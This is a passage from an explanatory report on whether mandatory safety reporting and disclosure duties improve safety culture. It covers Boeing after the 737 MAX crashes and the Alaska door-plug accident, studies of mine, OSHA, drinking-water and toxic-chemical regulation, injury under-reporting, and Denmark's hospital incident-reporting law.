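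In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but signed a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. It also had to strengthen its controls against fraud, meet prosecutors at least every quarter, report on its progress every year and disclose any evidence that its staff had defrauded a regulator or an airline. Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor. Because the terms covered fraud, Boeing did not have to tell prosecutors about a badly built aircraft unless someone had lied about it.

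In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected little benefit from a formal safety management system, like those now compulsory for American offshore operators, according to the FAA's expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. In 2015, well before the crashes, Boeing pledged to introduce such a system as part of a settlement of 13 FAA investigations. The FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary system in December 2020. Two months later, it collected a further $5.4 million from Boeing because the company had missed some of the settlement's targets.

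The 2020 Act required the FAA to make such systems compulsory for aircraft manufacturers. The FAA's rule took effect in May 2024 but gives Boeing until 2027 to comply. Manufacturers must give staff a confidential channel for reporting hazards and send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. Boeing had already launched an internal channel, Speak Up, in 2019.

### The expert panel of February 2024

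The Act also required an expert panel to examine whether Boeing had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities". From March 2023 the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees, from production workers to a member of Boeing's board, for at least an hour each.

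The panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff. Managers spoke of Boeing's "safety journey", but many employees did not know about its safety-culture programme or understand the programme's purpose. Staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that the safety management system would last. The panel found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's own descriptions. Product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of the annual bonus award for 2022.

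Some employees had good reason to fear retaliation. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate her complaint. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems, but Boeing did not consistently record concerns raised this way. Employees who filed a report did not always learn the outcome.

Boeing had moved its delegates into a separate part of the company, which the panel thought reduced the opportunities for interference. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some delegates said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Some delegates who worked as engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, which is a fairly clear example of decoupling. The FAA had also undermined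 its own delegates. Interviewees described cases in which its managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the delegates without consulting them.

The panel did find some progress. Safety training had become more practical each year, and a scheme in which trained employees taught colleagues about the safety management system was working well. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

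The panel's evidence has limits. The panel did not say how many interviewees feared retaliation, and it had no earlier assessment of the same kind for comparison. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them before their interviews. Several findings concern employees' vocabulary more than their conduct, and a mechanic can stop a bad installation without knowing the term "informed culture". The findings about who investigated complaints and who set delegates' pay are stronger because they describe arrangements that anyone can check.

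### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was completing its work, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plug had filled an unused exit, and its loss left a hole in the cabin wall. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers. In *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), it found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down had been missing since the aircraft left Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle.

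Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets. Boeing's instructions required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after they closed the plug. Nobody created the record, so the inspection did not happen. The only member of the door team with experience of opening such plugs was on leave. Investigators found records of 62 earlier openings or removals on 28 aircraft, but this count excludes any that nobody recorded.

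Boeing had known for years that employees had trouble with these instructions. The document was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than situations where staff had to make a record. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 it was involved in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, although some may have come after the accident.

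Information was therefore reaching both Boeing's managers and the regulator. FAA production rules also required Boeing to correct such faults, much as American nuclear plants must through their corrective action programmes. Boeing responded mostly with reminders and revisions, which the FAA accepted even though the problems kept returning. In June 2023 Boeing began a fuller risk assessment under its voluntary safety management system. The assessment was still unfinished when the door plug came off, and Boeing issued revised instructions in June 2024.

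Managers also failed to assess the effects of losing experienced staff. In the decade before the investigation, the share of the 737 programme's employees with more than ten years' experience fell from nearly half to between 25 and 30 per cent. Boeing's senior vice president of quality knew of no risk assessment of the change. By early 2023, experienced employees were reporting that their new colleagues needed more training.

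The FAA also had difficulty recognising a pattern. It normally destroyed records of closed investigations after five years. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton, but none specifically mentioned the removal instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the agency audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year without clear standards for what the audits should cover. None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited Boeing's voluntary safety management system or been trained to oversee one.

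In its case summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named ineffective FAA surveillance as a contributing cause. The NTSB did not blame Boeing's safety culture, because it had been unable to assess that culture. It had planned to survey the workforce in October 2024, but a seven-week strike prevented this. By December it had decided that the answers would no longer show what the culture had been like in September 2023.

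Most of the production workers interviewed were comfortable raising concerns with their managers. A few feared reprisals, and several mentioned pressure at work, although most did not consider it undue. There is no evidence that a manager overruled a warning about the missing bolts, so the accident differed from the Challenger launch. It was closer to Texas City, where managers knew of a recurring weakness and did not deal with it properly.

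### The fine and the end of the criminal case

After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million fine for hundreds of quality violations at Renton and at the Kansas factory that made the fuselages. Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

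The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a delegate correctly concluded that a 737 MAX did not meet the required standards, but a Boeing employee from outside the delegates' unit pressed for approval so that the company could deliver the plane on schedule. The 2020 Act prohibits very similar conduct but did not prevent this pressure.

The FAA said it had imposed the largest fine the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of Boeing, objected that the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. The fine is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The production limit, which lasted until October 2025, was probably a much stronger incentive because it restricted how many aircraft Boeing could sell.

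The criminal case ended without a conviction. The door plug came off two days before the three-year term of the deferred prosecution agreement was due to end. In May 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December. In 2025 the government agreed not to prosecute, and in return Boeing committed about $1.1 billion to penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance, and agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public.

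### Boeing's account of its improvement

Boeing has made many practical changes since the accident. New members of the 737 door team must now perform each task ten times under supervision. An aircraft may not move to the next position in the factory until staff have completed specified work or assessed the risk of postponing it. Boeing also worked with the FAA to choose six measures of production health, such as hours of rework per aircraft, and a poor result prompts a risk assessment. These changes go further than the earlier reminders because they affect when work can proceed.

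Boeing says in *Strengthening Safety & Quality* that it has strengthened confidentiality in Speak Up and trained managers in safety culture. Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August 2024. Jennifer Homendy, the head of the NTSB, credited him with many safety improvements but said more was needed (OPB, 2025). The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it again let Boeing issue them, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

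In April 2024 Boeing said that employees had submitted more than six times as many Speak Up reports since January as in the same period of 2023, which it called a sign of progress towards a robust reporting culture. That may be right, since hospital units with better teamwork sometimes report more errors. But a frightening accident had just occurred and managers were asking everyone to speak up, so reports would probably have risen even if employees' trust in the company had not grown. Some of the increase could also reflect worse problems in the factory.

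The FAA also received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing from employees and others in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A rise in reports to a regulator can be a bad sign, as the survey of American nuclear sites suggested, but the FAA was publicly inviting complaints about Boeing, which makes this increase harder to interpret. Figures on what happened to the reports, and to the people who made them, would be more useful than either total.

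Other evidence of staff views is mixed. According to press reports, about two-thirds of employees in a 2025 company survey said they were proud to work at Boeing, down from about nine in ten in 2013. But pride does not measure safety climate, and a recent strike and large job cuts may have affected the answers. Boeing told Zonebourse in 2026 that its staff and customers were seeing improvements, while two former managers said the underlying problems remained. The former managers' knowledge of the factories may be out of date, and Boeing has an obvious interest in giving a favourable account.

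### Whether the duties failed or came too late

| Duty | In force when workers built the Alaska aircraft? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the FAA about critical systems in new designs | Yes | The door-plug case did not test this duty |
| Report interference with delegates | Yes | An employee still put pressure on a delegate |
| Prevent fraud and report it to prosecutors | Yes | Prosecutors found a breach |
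| Correct faults in production, under older FAA rules | Yes | The same problems kept returning |
| Run a safety management system | No, not until 2027 | Boeing's voluntary system did not identify the risk in time |

Supporters of the new duties can fairly argue that the accident cannot show how well the most important one, a compulsory safety management system, would work. Congress ordered these systems in 2020, but Boeing does not have to comply until more than six years later. At the time of the accident, Boeing's system was voluntary and FAA inspectors were not yet overseeing it.

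But the rule's lateness only partly explains what happened. Boeing promised a safety management system in 2015 and could have completed it without waiting for a rule. The older duty to correct faults already applied to the removal instructions, but neither Boeing nor the FAA made sure the corrections worked. An earlier deadline for the new system might have changed little if Boeing and the FAA had treated the system's findings the same way.

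Since 2024, there is more evidence of improvement in Boeing's decisions than in its culture. The company now stops some work that it would previously have let continue, but it made these changes while the FAA was limiting its output and senior FAA officials were meeting with it every week. The NTSB has recommended an independent review of safety culture across Boeing's commercial aircraft business. A review that repeated the 2024 panel's questions could show whether employees now trust the reporting system more.

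Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that Boeing is trying to raise production from 42 aircraft a month to 47, although it says it will not rush. It also plans to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial aircraft business. In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general announced a new audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers. Before the accident, nobody appears to have assessed the risk of losing experienced workers, so the job cuts will be an early test of Boeing's new processes.

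## Statistical studies of what mandatory disclosure does to safety

All American nuclear plants had the same duty to correct faults, and Boeing is a single company, so neither case shows what would have happened without the rules. A few statistical studies come closer because they compare mines, factories or water suppliers covered by a law with similar ones that were not. Most of these laws exposed violations to a wider audience. One set instead required companies to examine their own risks.

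### Comparing changes in two groups

Suppose a law requires publicly traded companies, but not private owners, to publish their mines' safety records. The table gives invented injury rates per 100 workers.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines under the law | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Other mines | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The injury rate fell by 0.8 at the mines under the law. It also fell by 0.4 at the other mines, perhaps because the whole industry bought better equipment, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole 0.8 to the law. Comparing the two groups only after the law would also be misleading, because the mines under the law were already safer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the fall at the other mines from the fall at the mines under the law, which leaves 0.4. Without the law, the rate at the mines it covered would have been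 2.6, so the law reduced injuries by about 15 per cent.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Even if they did, some other event could have affected one group more than the other just as the law took effect.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

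In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the owner must also announce the order to investors within four business days.

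Nearly all of this information was already public. The federal mine safety agency inspects surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and since 2000 it had put the results for each mine online, typically within 24 hours of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) therefore examines what happens when a law puts known violations in front of more people. The working paper, published as a journal article in 2017, compares mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with other American mines from 2002 to 2013. The analysis of citations covers 2,726 mines under the rule and 23,533 outside it. The analysis of injuries excludes very small mines and covers 2,168 mines under the rule and 8,321 outside it.

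| Outcome | Main estimate of the law's effect | Range across statistical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | −11% | −11% to −13% |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | −13% | −12% to −16% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | −7.1% | One method only |

All these effects were statistically significant. The ranges show how much the estimates varied with the method, not their margins of error. Serious injuries are those that killed someone, caused permanent disability or kept a worker off work for at least a week. Mines under the rule averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. At a mine of that size, a 13 per cent reduction would mean about one fewer serious injury every five years.

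The fall in productivity suggests that managers gave up some output for safety. A company that only wanted its safety record to look better would gain nothing by digging coal more slowly. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the slower work raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue, assuming a wage of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton. However, their productivity figures cover only coal mines and start in 2006, so there is less data for checking earlier trends.

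### Whether the law caused the improvement

Fewer citations could mean that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie had earlier found that restaurant inspectors more often gave scores just above the threshold for a better grade once customers could see the grades. Mine inspectors might similarly have recorded serious violations as minor ones, which owners did not have to disclose. Minor citations would then have risen, but Christensen and colleagues found that they fell too. Serious citations fell slightly more, although the difference was not statistically significant, so a little leniency remains possible.

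Minor citations fell even though owners did not have to disclose them. This is weak evidence of a changed culture, because the same training or repair can prevent both minor violations and those that owners had to disclose, and a mine could still be fined for minor ones.

Public anger after Upper Big Branch may also explain the pattern, since it might have put more pressure on large companies with public shareholders than on private owners. The researchers looked for the same pattern after the Sago mine disaster of January 2006, which attracted similar attention in newspapers and online searches. Congress also passed a new safety law that year, but it covered every mine. The two groups of mines responded alike after Sago. This makes public anger a less convincing explanation, though one earlier episode cannot rule it out.

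Most of the difference came from improvement at the mines under the rule, rather than from worsening safety at privately owned mines, where the financial crisis might have forced owners to spend less on it. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, and matching mines by size and type hardly changed the estimates. SEC-registered owners showed no sign of selling their most dangerous mines to private firms more often. They did become about 4 per cent more likely to close those mines, which protects miners but does not mean that people at the remaining mines worked more safely.

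### Why public information could still matter

The law changed who was likely to see each mine's citation record and who had to sign it. The mine's managers and the government already knew about the citations, so the law could not have worked by revealing hazards to the managers.

Layers of ownership had made the records hard to use. For example, the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming belongs to Bridger Coal. The electricity company PacifiCorp owns two-thirds of Bridger Coal, and PacifiCorp is part of Warren Buffett's conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. Before 2010, an investor who wanted Berkshire's safety record had to work out which mines it owned and look up each one. Afterwards, Berkshire had to publish a table of its mines in a report that its top executives had to certify.

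Share prices provide some evidence of pressure from investors. Before the law, an owner's share price did not detectably fall in the five trading days after an imminent danger order. Once companies had to announce the orders themselves, it fell by an average of 0.7 per cent. A company's first announcement brought a larger fall than later ones, about 2 per cent over two days. Most of these results only just passed a lenient statistical test, and three-quarters of the companies never made such an announcement.

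Mutual funds also reduced their holdings after the orders, and reduced them more once companies had to announce the orders. Funds that describe themselves as socially responsible cut their holdings by nearly 16 per cent more than other funds did, but together they owned only about 0.3 per cent of the average company, so they are unlikely to have moved the share price much on their own.

Executives may also have disliked signing a list of violations or looking worse than their competitors. Christensen and colleagues consider this plausible but could not measure it. If investors caused most of the improvement, a similar law might do little at private companies, which have no public share price to protect, whereas embarrassment could affect executives at any company.

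### Press releases about other employers

Publicity can also affect companies that are not named. In 2009 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy covered any case with a fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

An employer fined $39,000, just below the threshold, probably differs little from one fined $41,000, but only the second would normally appear in a press release. If nearby workplaces improve more after fines just above the threshold than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely reason. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this comparison and found that other facilities complied better and had fewer injuries after a release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve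 compliance as much. *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*, an article in the building magazine JLC, gives the improvement at other facilities as 73 per cent.

The main difficulty is that OSHA observes compliance only at the workplaces it inspects, and a press release may affect which ones it inspects. Suppose local workers read about a violator and begin complaining to OSHA about minor problems. Inspectors might then visit more workplaces that were already fairly safe, and the average number of violations would fall even if no employer had changed anything. Johnson sets out this problem formally in an online appendix. The fall in injuries suggests that employers did change, because that result does not depend on which workplaces OSHA inspected.

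Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. If so, the effect would depend on workers hearing the news and being able to respond. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association suggests that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

These employers had no new duty to report anything, because OSHA chose the cases and wrote the press releases. The study therefore shows how effective publicity can be, but not whether companies would disclose their own bad news.

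### Water suppliers that had to tell their customers

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required American community water suppliers to produce annual customer reports that included any violations of water standards. *The impacts of the “right to know”* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The Transparency Policy Project reports a fall of 40 to 57 per cent in severe health violations.

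Bennear and Olmstead later worked with Jonathan Baker on a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), which used records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. Suppliers serving up to 500 people only had to provide a report on request. Those serving more had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving at least 10,000 had to mail it. Those serving at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

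The researchers matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Suppliers that had to publish a report had about 0.04 fewer health-based violations a year, from an average of about 0.12, a reduction of 33 per cent. The improvement lasted through the four years for which the researchers had data. They also repeated the analysis as if the law had begun in each year from 1994 to 1997 and found no effect, which suggests that violation trends in the two groups were not already diverging before the law.

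The national study supports the size of the Massachusetts result but casts doubt on the idea that mailing caused it. The mailing requirement made no clear difference in the main comparison, though it had a small effect in another version of the analysis. The overall result also depended partly on larger suppliers. When the researchers excluded those serving more than 10,000 people and fully adjusted for differences in size, they could no longer detect an effect.

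Customers could not easily have punished a bad supplier, since nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. They could have applied political pressure, but the reduction did not vary consistently with their income, education, race or party. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that suppliers learned to run their treatment better. Violations had already fallen in 1998, although customers did not receive the first reports until July 1999. This suggests that at least some managers acted before any customer could read them, perhaps because they knew the year's violations would become public.

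Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to Hopkins's idea that new practices can take hold and last. But the reporting duty stayed in force throughout, so the study cannot show whether suppliers would have kept the practices without it. They may also have bought better equipment, which would keep reducing violations whatever the staff believed.

### Plants that had to plan their own improvements

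Unlike a duty to disclose violations, management-based regulation requires companies to look for hazards and plan how to reduce them. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws of this kind, which required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and make plans to reduce the risk. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) give a similar example from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which requires managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan and train employees, but does not prescribe any technology or level of safety.

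Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent. A traditional rule might require a filter on its chimney or limit its emissions. Under a planning law, the factory has to find out where it loses the solvent and set goals and procedures for using or releasing less. Its managers may then discover that a lid on the cleaning tank would cut emissions more than a filter would.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under these laws with those in other states. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to reduce waste at its source, for example by changing the production process instead of treating the waste afterwards. This counts against the strongest version of decoupling, in which managers write a plan for the regulator and then ignore it.

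States that adopt planning laws may also enforce their other environmental rules more strictly, which could account for part of the difference. The plants also supply the release figures themselves. A later paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used the different dates on which states adopted their programmes and also found effects on toxic releases. It warns, however, that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

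Some states have similar workplace safety laws that require employers to run a programme to find and prevent hazards. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) associates these laws with fewer serious injuries on construction sites and a shift towards milder ones. Sites may have become safer, but the shift could also result from employers recording more of their minor injuries.

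Of these laws, those that require planning come closest to making organisations examine their own risks, but toxic releases are an easier target than rare accidents. A plant can measure its solvent losses every month, and if it reduces them it buys less solvent. Managers who plan against an explosion that might happen once in 50 years may never see any benefit.

### Whether recorded improvements are real

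Better safety figures may only mean that fewer people are reporting problems. Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate* explains that a worker may not report an injury to the employer, or the employer may not report it to the regulator. The systematic review *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* found that under-reporting was common, especially among low-paid ethnic minorities and people in poor psychosocial working conditions.

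The companies with the worst safety climate may also have the least reliable injury figures. In 2008 Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared under-reporting at 37 construction companies. Those with a poor safety climate left 81 per cent of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47 per cent at those with a good one, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. If each had 100 eligible injuries, a company with a poor climate would report 19 and one with a good climate would report 53, so a regulator relying on those figures would think the first was nearly three times as safe.

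A law that improves reporting could therefore appear to fail even if it reduces injuries. Suppose it turns the poor climate into a good one and halves the company's injuries from 100 to 50. The company would report 53 per cent of the 50, or about 27 injuries, compared with 19 before the law. A law could just as easily appear to succeed without making anyone safer. If a company still had 100 injuries but reported 46 of them instead of 53, its recorded rate would fall by 13 per cent, the same as the main estimate in the mining study.

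Asking workers directly avoids part of the problem. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* draws on interviews with 1,203 workers on large Ethiopian building sites in 2023. Workers who described a poor safety climate had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting an injury in the past year (margin of error 1.06 to 2.21). An injury may have worsened a worker's opinion of the site, so this does not show that a poor climate caused the injuries. But the association suggests that low recorded injury rates at companies with a poor safety climate deserve suspicion.

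| Outcome | Who records it | How a false improvement could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Government inspectors | Inspectors become more lenient |
| Serious mine injuries | Mine operators | Operators leave injuries out |
| Violations after a press release | Government inspectors | Inspectors visit different workplaces |
| Drinking water violations | Suppliers and state agencies | Suppliers time their tests to avoid violations, or states do not pass them on |
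| Toxic releases | The plants | Plants underestimate what they release |

The injury results from the mines are more trustworthy than most. Christensen and colleagues left out minor injuries, which are the easiest to conceal, and failing to report a serious one can bring up to five years in prison. Companies had to list deaths in the new financial reports but not other injuries, so the law gave them little additional reason to hide nonfatal ones.

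The water figures are less reliable. A government audit in 2011 estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health-based violations to the federal government. Earlier research also found that some suppliers arranged their sampling to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper, and collecting those for Massachusetts alone had taken a year.

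### Frequent injuries and rare catastrophes

All these studies measure events that happen often enough to count. Catastrophes are much harder to study this way. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five American mine disasters between 2000 and 2014, or about one every three years. At that rate, any four-year period has roughly a one in four chance of passing without a disaster, so a few quiet years after a new law would prove very little. If the law halved the rate, researchers would need about 60 years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard.

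Studies of frequent events cannot simply replace that evidence, because a site can have a low injury rate and still be at risk of a disaster, as Texas City was before the explosion. Citations are probably a better guide to that risk than injuries, because an inspector can cite a mine for poor ventilation before gas builds up and explodes. But the 11 per cent fall in citations covers many kinds of violation, and could have happened with little change in the few that might kill dozens of people.

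Government inspectors had found the violations in the mine reports and press releases, so a company could not shorten the list by running fewer tests. A duty to report internal findings can backfire by encouraging companies to test less, so the estimated effects may be too optimistic for laws that rely on companies to discover and disclose their own hazards.

None of the four main studies measured safety culture. A manager might repair a mine roof out of fear for the share price or out of greater concern for miners, and the figures would look the same. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to survey or interview staff at companies with and without a disclosure requirement, before and after it took effect, and then see which improvements lasted if the government repealed it.

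## Evaluations and staff surveys of reporting schemes in hospitals and transport

The closest evidence on whether reporting obligations change safety culture comes from hospitals, airlines and railways, where researchers have asked staff why they report mistakes or keep quiet, and have sometimes watched them at work. The schemes differ in design. Denmark requires doctors and nurses to report but protects them from punishment, England can prosecute a hospital that hides harm from a patient, and reporting is voluntary for American pilots and railway workers.

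### More recorded errors on better-led wards

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a team studying medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but they had more. Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, explains how the study worked.

Medical investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited each unit every day and collected confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes.

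Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Rates were higher in units where staff gave better ratings to the nurse manager's coaching (correlation 0.74), the unit's performance (0.76) and relationships within the unit (0.74). The second researcher's ranking also matched the error rates closely, although one unit was clearly out of place.

Edmondson concluded that the number of recorded errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to reveal them. A ward where staff hide their mistakes can therefore look safer than one where staff make fewer. Under-reporting can likewise make construction companies with a poor safety climate look safer than they are.

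Her data give some support to this reading. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated strongly with the manager's coaching (0.79). For errors that the investigators also found in patients' charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Unpreventable drug reactions, which staff had no reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership.

The study covered only eight units, however, so one unusual ward could change a correlation considerably, and nearly half of those surveyed did not reply. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so the open wards may have made more or fewer mistakes than the others.

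In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson stressed that the effect arose in small work groups of about four to 20 people and was not a matter of "organizational culture". Wards in the same hospital could differ sharply. In the open ones, nurse managers often discussed their own mistakes with staff, while a nurse in a punitive one said her manager had made her feel like a naughty two-year-old. This is a difficulty for laws that bind a whole hospital, because the same rule will reach staff through many different managers.

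The share of actual events that staff report is a better measure than the number of reports. Researchers can estimate this share by counting events another way, such as by reading patients' charts, and checking how many also appear in the reporting system. Such figures exist for Denmark and the United States.

### Denmark's duty to report and its shield

In 2001 a review of 1,097 Danish patient records found that 9 per cent of hospital patients had experienced an adverse event, meaning harm caused by their care rather than their illness. The reviewers judged 40 per cent of these events preventable. Hospital owners, health workers, patients' groups and drug companies then agreed on a reporting system through the newly founded Danish Society for Patient Safety, and in 2003 parliament voted unanimously to make it law.

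*The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) describes three duties under a Danish law that took effect in January 2004. Frontline staff must report adverse events and near misses, hospital owners must act on the reports, and a national authority must pass on the lessons. The law covered only hospitals at first, and later also pharmacies, general practice and municipal care.

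The law also protects people from being punished as a result of reporting, but it does not excuse the mistakes they report. Suppose a nurse connects a patient to the wrong drip and reports it. Her report cannot lead to discipline by her employer, supervisory action by the health authority or punishment by a court. If the patient complains, the complaint can still lead to discipline, but the people handling it must establish the facts without seeing her report.

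Health workers filed 5,740 reports in the first year, nearly twice as many as the authority had expected, and most gave their names. The Copenhagen hospitals introduced a checking procedure in all their surgical departments after receiving 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Staff had caught five of these errors before the first cut. Lundgaard and colleagues found little to praise at the national level, where by late 2005 the authority had posted six alerts and suggested only a few changes. Their criticism carries some weight because they belonged to the society that had promoted the law.

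### Little fear, but few reports

According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, an official evaluation of the law's first two years concluded that the system had contributed considerably to a safety culture. Doctors said they had reported 85 per cent of the adverse events they were involved in, and nurses 89 per cent. Two-thirds of staff were very or extremely confident that their reports would stay confidential, and very few held back reports for fear of sanctions.

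Those percentages rely on what staff remembered and were willing to admit. A later count at a regional hospital's emergency department found much lower reporting. In that count, 98 nurses and 26 doctors listed 742 adverse events from the previous month, but the national database had received only 27 reports from the department, fewer than 4 per cent of that number. Some people had probably listed the same event, and many events were minor, such as missing documents. But a diary that staff kept over the same month recorded 214 events, about eight times the number in the database. The events in the database were no more severe than those in the diary, so staff were not saving their reports for the worst cases.

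Since so few people feared punishment, they must have had other reasons for not reporting. In the 2006 evaluation, 16 per cent of doctors and 20 per cent of nurses said they did not report because they doubted that the system could prevent future incidents. Some also thought that hospitals handled reports badly. In the emergency department, 36 per cent disagreed that they got good feedback after serious events. Others were too busy or did not know what counted as an adverse event.

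Moeller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved*, surveyed the staff responsible for handling reports at four hospital units in one region about what happened after a report. Of the 231 staff, 185 answered at least part of the questionnaire. Most spoke to the person who had reported an event if that person worked in the same unit, but did so much less often if the reporter worked elsewhere.

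Only two-thirds of respondents said they evaluated the changes they made, and just over half of those often or always checked whether the changes had worked. Forty-five per cent said that personal factors were often or always a cause of errors, but only 16 per cent said this about the way work was organised, which is a poor sign in a scheme meant to look beyond individual blame. Respondents were describing their own work, so the true picture may be worse.

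Denmark also fell short of its national duty to learn from reports. In *Report on Patientombuddet's work with patient safety incidents* (2015), the state auditor, Rigsrevisionen, concluded that the agency then in charge was not providing the national overview it was supposed to. Its staff had to go through reports by hand and could review only a limited number, so they risked losing many of the lessons. The agency also knew little about whether hospitals found its publications useful. For *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (2010), Jensen, Christensen and colleagues had already searched the literature and interviewed people who worked with the system. They named the lack of follow-up and feedback as one of the biggest barriers to reporting, and found no evidence that the law had made patients safer. This does not show that the law had no effect, since Danish researchers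 had barely tried to measure one.

### An attempt to abolish the duty

In July 2024 Denmark's health ministry published a draft bill, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2024), that would have ended the duty to report and closed the national database, as part of a plan to cut 1,000 government jobs. The change would have directly tested whether a culture can outlast the law that encouraged it. The ministry called the system a success and argued that hospitals no longer needed central rules because a culture of learning and openness was now firmly established in the health service.

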